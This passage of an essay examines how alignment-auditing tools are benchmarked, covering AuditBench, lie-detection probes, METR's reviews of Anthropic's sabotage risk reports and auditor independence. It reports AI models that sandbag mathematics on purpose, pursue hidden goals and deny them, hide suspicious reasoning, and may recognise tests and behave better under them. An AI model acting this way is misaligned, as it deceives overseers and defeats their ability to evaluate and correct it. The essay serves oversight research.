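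Other damage makes a fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about buying a car with a single "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reasons, so an auditor could learn little by questioning it. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens, one of the white-box tools tested on AuditBench, revealed more about the planted habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A correlation across 19 models doesn't establish the cause, but it is a reason to doubt that planted faults are always easier to find than natural ones.

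A fairer test needs natural faults with known answers. Some models from China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using them to test tools for uncovering what a model knows but doesn't say. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took 90 questions from that work and tested probes on the answers. They also tested probes on eight models that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it:

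| Kind of falsehood | Probe score (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Political falsehoods, five larger models | 98% or more |
| Denials of planted goals, five models | 90.4% to 99.7% |
| Denials of planted goals, two models | 81% and 83% |
| Denials of a planted goal, one model | 63% |

Here the natural falsehoods were generally easier to detect than the planted ones. The comparison is uneven because the two tests used different models, and the political test kept only answers that a judge rated clearly true or clearly false.

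The lowest score may also be low because honest answers were labelled as lies, since testers know how they trained a model but not necessarily what it believes. That model had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it didn't believe it had this goal when they asked. Once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, the score rose to 93%. *Did you lie?* (2026), the source of seven of the eight models, reports evidence for the wider concern that models with planted faults may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

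How a model came to deceive may also matter less than a first experiment suggests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an apparent difference between models that deceive because training rewarded it and models that deceive on instruction, but the difference did not reappear in other model families.

Some researchers defend artificial cases because today's natural faults may be a poor guide to future ones. A forum comment, *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot*, argues that future systems may know when someone is testing them and may scheme against the testers, and that researchers can rarely observe this behaviour in current models but can imitate it with planted faults. The post *narrow finetuning is different* urges caution about generalising from narrow training, but suggests that a future model's tendency to scheme might also show up in unrelated situations. If it did,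 the traces that make planted faults unrealistic today would be realistic.

### Mapping where tools succeed

Whether a test case is "realistic" is hard to argue about in general, but testers can measure how closely it resembles the cases a user has. Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues developed a way to do this called instance space analysis. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (2023) applies it to tools that generate tests for programs. For SAT solvers, the steps would be:

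1. Collect many formulas and measure features that might affect difficulty, such as size, clauses per variable and the strength of communities.
2. Run every solver on every formula and record the results.
3. Combine the features into two coordinates, so that each formula becomes a point on a map.
4. Mark each solver's footprint, the region where it is likely to do well.

A chip maker can then measure the same features of its own formulas and place them on the map. If they lie among formulas that testers have tried, the results there are a reasonable guide. If they lie in an empty region, the benchmark provides no evidence about them, even if it contains many formulas elsewhere. *Benchmarking in Optimization* describes extending this method with a program that evolves new test cases to fill such gaps. These artificial cases are useful because of where they lie on the map, even if no customer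 ever submitted them.

*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) describes a method that is meant to compare algorithms independently of the choice of test data, and lists uses in scheduling, packing and classification. The method achieves this only if the features capture what makes a case hard. On a map based only on size and communities, a hard formula hidden among thousands of easy clusters could appear next to the industrial formulas, and a user would wrongly expect a quick answer.

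For language models, researchers don't yet know which features to measure. One candidate is how often a model shows its planted behaviour, but the tools' results varied widely even when Szablewski and colleagues held that rate nearly constant. The map would probably also need to include the training method, the amount of damage and the strength of any readable trace. Natural faults with known answers, such as the political falsehoods, would supply only a few points, leaving most of the region that matters to an auditor empty.

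## What would honest benchmarking of alignment techniques require?

Researchers in SAT solving, verification and adversarial testing have found and corrected many misleading scores in their own fields. Their remedies suggest seven requirements for a benchmark of alignment techniques, but each one meets an obstacle:

| Requirement | Example from an older field | Obstacle in alignment |
|---|---|---|
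| Testers know the right answers | RERS generates programs with known errors | Nobody has a full list of a real model's faults |
| Tools supply evidence that others can check | SAT solvers write proofs | No proof format exists for "this model is aligned" |
| A false assurance costs more than no answer | SV-COMP deducts points for wrong proofs | Testers can't be sure that any model is free of faults |
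| Testers are independent of builders | Competition organisers run the tools themselves | Few outsiders can examine the leading models |
| Builders can't see the cases, and organisers keep replacing them | SAT Competition entrants contribute new formulas | Each new case may mean training another model |
| Builders publish the conditions under which a tool works | Astrée's project page lists the programs it can't handle | Researchers don't know which conditions matter |
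| Researchers get credit for breaking a tool | The SAT Competition offered an award for the smallest unsolved formula | A published weakness can help attackers |

A language model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, which could distort the results of even a benchmark that met all seven requirements.

### Rarer faults and real incidents

Anthropic (2025) concluded in a pilot report that there was a very low but not negligible risk of its model Claude Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. Part of the evidence was that people and AI agents had found a planted objective in another model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument at Anthropic's request. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls such trials promising, but objects that the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger.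 Finding it is weak evidence that Anthropic would catch a rarer or more sophisticated fault.

Testers could meet this objection by varying how rare the fault is, much as testers of program checkers can keep adding flags. One model might misbehave in one conversation in 10, another in one in 1,000, and a third in one in 100,000. An auditor who only sampled ordinary conversations would need about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault once. A tool that finds it with a few hundred conversations must be getting its evidence some other way.

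Real incidents can supply natural faults with known answers. METR recommends that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and test its monitors on incidents people have identified or on models with planted faults. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed. Each such case could become a test for the next assessment.

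A collection of incidents would over-represent faults that somebody noticed, as collections of real software bugs do. The incidents also have to match the tool's purpose. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but decided against it because Anthropic was monitoring for different things.

### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

METR mainly disagreed with the 2026 report about whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since Opus 4.6 may have recognised them as tests. METR had raised the same concern about Opus 4, which could have learned during training to recognise a test and react to it without writing anything about it.

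Testers know which conversations are tests, so they can check whether a model can tell too. They can show it a mixture of test conversations and real ones and ask which is which. If the model does no better than guessing, it probably isn't adjusting its behaviour to the tests, though it could be hiding its ability. METR suggests first training the model to do well at the task, which would make hiding harder. If the trained model still can't tell the two kinds apart, testers have much better reason to trust the behaviour they see in tests.

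The result would hold only for the tests in the mixture. If the model can identify those tests, testers learn that they need more realistic ones, but they don't learn how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

### Fourteen faults out of fourteen

Even a perfect score on planted faults supports only a modest claim. The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose a tool misses a fraction *p* of all faults of some kind. If testers plant *n* independent faults of that kind, the tool finds all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

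*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent faults planted, all found | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 56 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

AuditBench has only 14 planted behaviours, so a tool that found all of them could still be missing almost one in five among faults in general. If it missed one of the 14, the upper bound on its miss rate would rise to about 30%. No tool has come close to a perfect record on AuditBench.

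AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each shared by four models, so the bound of 5% for 56 faults would be too low. If ρ is the correlation between a tool's results on two models with the same behaviour, the 56 models are equivalent to roughly 56/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 22 models and a bound of about 12%. Even the 14 behaviours are not fully independent, because several involve pleasing the user. One model flatters everybody, another agrees with users who are wrong, and a third tries to make users emotionally attached to it.

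Repeating the test doesn't help much either. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 896 times with each tool, but the agent was looking for the same 14 behaviours throughout. Counting those runs as independent faults would wrongly give a tool that succeeded every time a bound of 0.3%.

The formula also applies to false alarms. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, a researcher correctly classified three saboteurs and two harmless models. The upper bounds are 63% for the rate of missed saboteurs and 78% for the rate of false alarms, so the result is encouraging but gives very little information about how often the method would be wrong.

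All these bounds apply only to faults like those planted. If a future model has a different kind of fault, 299 successes out of 299 set no upper limit on the chance that the tool will miss it.

### What an all-clear should cost

An auditor who finds a fault can publish the prompts and the model's answers, which together are close to a certificate because anyone with access to the model can rerun the prompts. There is no comparable evidence to publish when an auditor finds no fault.

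The nearest substitute is a written argument that other people can check. Anthropic's pilot report considers nine ways in which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. It also makes three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

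METR graded the reasoning and the evidence for each claim. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low.

The review also led Anthropic to revise its statement to METR that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning while still having them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. But careful reviewers can still disagree about an argument, and no program can check the argument the way a proof checker checks a proof. The first claim will also stop being true as models improve.

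Benchmark organisers can at least penalise tools for carelessly reporting that a model has no problems, which AuditBench's lenient scoring doesn't do. They could add models with nothing planted in them, accept "none" and "unknown" as answers, and adopt SV-COMP's penalties, under which a tool should declare a system correct only if that verdict is at least 94% likely to be right.

Suppose half the models have a planted fault and a tool never raises a false alarm. By the author's calculation, an all-clear is then right with probability 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the miss rate. This probability is above 94% only if *p* is below about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is that low, the tool would have to find 47 independent planted faults without missing one, which is more than three times the number of behaviours in AuditBench.

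Penalties for false alarms are harder to apply because a model with no planted faults may still have natural ones. If a tool reports a fault in such a model, the organisers should use the tool's evidence to try to reproduce it before deducting points, and give credit if they succeed.

### New cases and stated limits

AuditBench's models and list of behaviours are public. Organisers could instead use a new private set each year and publish it afterwards, as the SAT Competition does with its new formulas. A team can write 20 formulas fairly easily, but training dozens of models takes money and skill. Outsiders also can't check secret cases for mistakes, and AuditBench needed a correction even after its announcement.

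Even the older fields haven't settled how to replace benchmark cases. The open questions in the programme of *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* (2025), a Dagstuhl seminar for competition organisers, include how to avoid running much the same benchmarks every year without adding so much randomness that the results become meaningless. They also include what a "fair" selection is and how to reduce overfitting with measures that researchers will find reasonable.

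Alignment researchers can start with an easier safeguard, which is to develop techniques on some cases and reserve others for testing. When Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team began in 2024, it had just trained models with backdoors that survived safety training. The team was willing to let colleagues improve their techniques on these models, but wanted to hold out other, more natural examples of deception for testing.

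Stating a tool's limits takes even less work. On AuditBench, the entry for scaffolded text completion could read: "This tool was tested on Llama 3.3 70B with one planted behaviour. It succeeded in about 85% of runs when the behaviour was planted using documents and about 31% when it was planted using conversations. False alarms were not measured." A buyer would learn more from this than from the tool's overall success rate of 58.0%.

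METR used a checklist to state the conditions behind its conclusion about a whole model. Early in its review of the Opus 4 report, it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous capability or penalised it for writing about deception in its reasoning. If one of these assumptions is false, METR's conclusion may not hold. METR published the checklist but not Anthropic's answers, so outsiders don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

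### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An independent tester needs access to the model, freedom to choose the tests and permission to publish a bad result. The existing arrangements provide these to different degrees:

| Testers | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team | Anthropic | The team, within its mandate | Anthropic |
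| METR, reviewing Anthropic's reports | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies access | METR chooses its questions; Anthropic decides what to share | METR, after Anthropic has checked for confidential material |
| US government testers | Presumably the government | Presumably the government | Confidentiality terms apply |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company under audit | The company and the auditor, unless they agree on a standard | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

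The Alignment Stress-Testing team tries to show that Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations can fail. It checks whether the routine tests used to decide if the company must pause development are good enough, but does not run those tests itself. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader, Hubinger (2024), pointed out that the company's voluntary safety policy had come to require internal review. Anthropic published the team's review and METR's with the Opus 4 report. The report's writers largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. For the Opus 4.6 report, the team and other technical staff could also read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

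Employees can see more than almost any outsider, but their employer pays them and decides what to release. If a team of employees finds nothing, outsiders also have to trust that it searched seriously.

METR is more independent of the company. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. It also tests some models after release without the developer's help, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) read a draft of the stress-testing team's review and five passages missing from the public report.

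METR's 2025 review still was not fully independent. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked it before publication. METR says the check was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any conclusions. To find out whether Anthropic's answers were accurate, METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one. It had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and its methods would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

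The terms have since improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under agreements that gave them no right to approve this industry-wide publication. However, METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence METR used, according to a summary quoted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

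In the United States, companies can also submit models to the government for testing. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that officials reviewed with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. It allows testing up to 30 days before a model's release, under confidentiality terms. A government can pay its own testers and doesn't need a developer's business, but if it can't publish what it finds, customers and other researchers learn little.

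### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Paid auditors may soon become common. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. In December the companies agreed on dates for hiring an auditor (31 December) and for minimum internal standards (31 January 2027), according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

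According to Mascellino, the auditors assess whether a company's controls work, but The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes them as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor can partly assess controls by checking that monitors are running and that staff respond to alerts. Assessing whether a system works as intended is close to assessing whether the model is aligned, and no auditor has a reliable method for that.

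Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on audit quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the objection is sound. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid the unfavourable reports that a good benchmark would reward.

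Someone other than management could order the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that pays its auditor directly could still reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing in advance that the auditor chooses the tests and may publish the results after a fixed delay.

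Benchmarks could help even if the accord stays vague. A company or its board could test an audit firm before hiring it by having it audit a few models, some with faults known only to a third party and some with none. A firm that reported the faulty models as clean would have trouble selling its assurance about a real model.

### Standards for reporting

Academic researchers face fewer of these conflicts, but they usually choose their own tests. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 best practices for AI benchmarks and assesses 24 benchmarks against them. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made the results easy to replicate. The researchers also published a checklist and a website with their assessments. Benchmark builders don't have to follow the checklist, but anyone can use it to criticise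 them publicly. Even a carefully documented benchmark can still be a showcase if its cases are easy.

Registered reports deal with the choice of tests more directly. In this format, which many scientific journals offer, reviewers judge a study's plan before the researchers collect any results. If they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome. The researchers find their own funding and propose the tests, but they can't swap a test once they see which technique is winning. They also get credit for a well-planned study in which a technique fails, because the journal still publishes it.

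Some researchers already fix part of a study in advance. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences before attacking them, and Kane and colleagues selected their AuditBench models by criteria they had set beforehand. Adaptive attacks are hard to plan in full because attackers have to respond to what a defence does. Attackers could still register the list of defences, the definition of success and the amount of effort they will spend, and leave the method open. Journal review is also slow, so a company may have replaced the model by the time the plan is approved.

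Organisers could also copy the award for the smallest unsolved formula and reward whoever plants the most conspicuous behaviour that every auditing tool misses. Builders would learn little from a fault that appears once in a million conversations, because almost any tool would miss it. If a fault appeared in half of all conversations and still escaped every tool, that would suggest the tools all lack something. Contributors would have to supply prompts that reliably bring out the behaviour, just as people who submit hand-made formulas have to prove their answers.

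### When a published weakness helps attackers

Publishing a hard SAT formula does no harm to a chip maker, but a published jailbreak may work on a company's chatbot until somebody fixes the weakness. Security researchers commonly tell the company first and publish later. This works well for a programming error that the company can correct in a month, but less well for a weakness with no known remedy, such as those Nasr and colleagues found in most of the twelve defences they attacked.

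In such cases researchers can publish the success rate and the general method but keep the exact prompts private. Readers then can't check the claim, which matters because some published jailbreaks produced mostly useless answers. A third party could rerun the private prompts to confirm the result.

AI models also learn from published text, so a description of a test may end up in the training data of the next model to take it. METR ended its 2025 review with a unique string of characters, a common way to let developers find a document and exclude it from training data. This works only if developers search for the string, and other websites that discuss the document may not include it.

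Companies can use the danger of disclosure as an excuse to withhold information, so an independent reviewer should check what they remove. Anthropic marked each redaction in its public report and gave two reasons for redacting, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. It then asked METR to comment on how much it had removed, whether the reasons were good, whether the public's interest outweighed them, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable on balance. It also recommended summarising some of the missing information about differences between models, and Anthropic added details.

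Keeping a weakness secret can also do harm, because other developers' systems may have it too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses some of its failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems.

### Would strict tests discourage new ideas?

Seven requirements may be too many for a young field. Strict tests could kill promising ideas early, as Hooker feared. A small research group can't train 56 models to try out an idea, and reviewers could easily turn a list of good practices into reasons to reject unusual papers. Desai similarly worries that audits could become so expensive that smaller AI companies go without them.

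These are good reasons not to make the requirements a condition of publishing. The evidence researchers have to provide should depend on what they claim. A paper that reports finding one planted fault in one model needs to demonstrate only that, and a favourable example is enough. A company that cites the same method as a reason to release a model is asking the public to rely on the method, so the company should meet all seven requirements or state which ones it doesn't meet.

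Shared benchmarks also make strict tests less work to run. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing agent, so a group with a new tool can test it without planting faults itself. The group would still need computers that can run a large model, but the release includes smaller models built on Qwen 3 14B.

Unfavourable results don't always end a line of research. Kantamneni helped lead the study in which ordinary probes beat those built on sparse autoencoders, and later helped develop natural language autoencoders, which did well on an auditing benchmark. One example can't show how often strict tests discourage people from pursuing good ideas, since researchers rarely publish the ideas they abandon.
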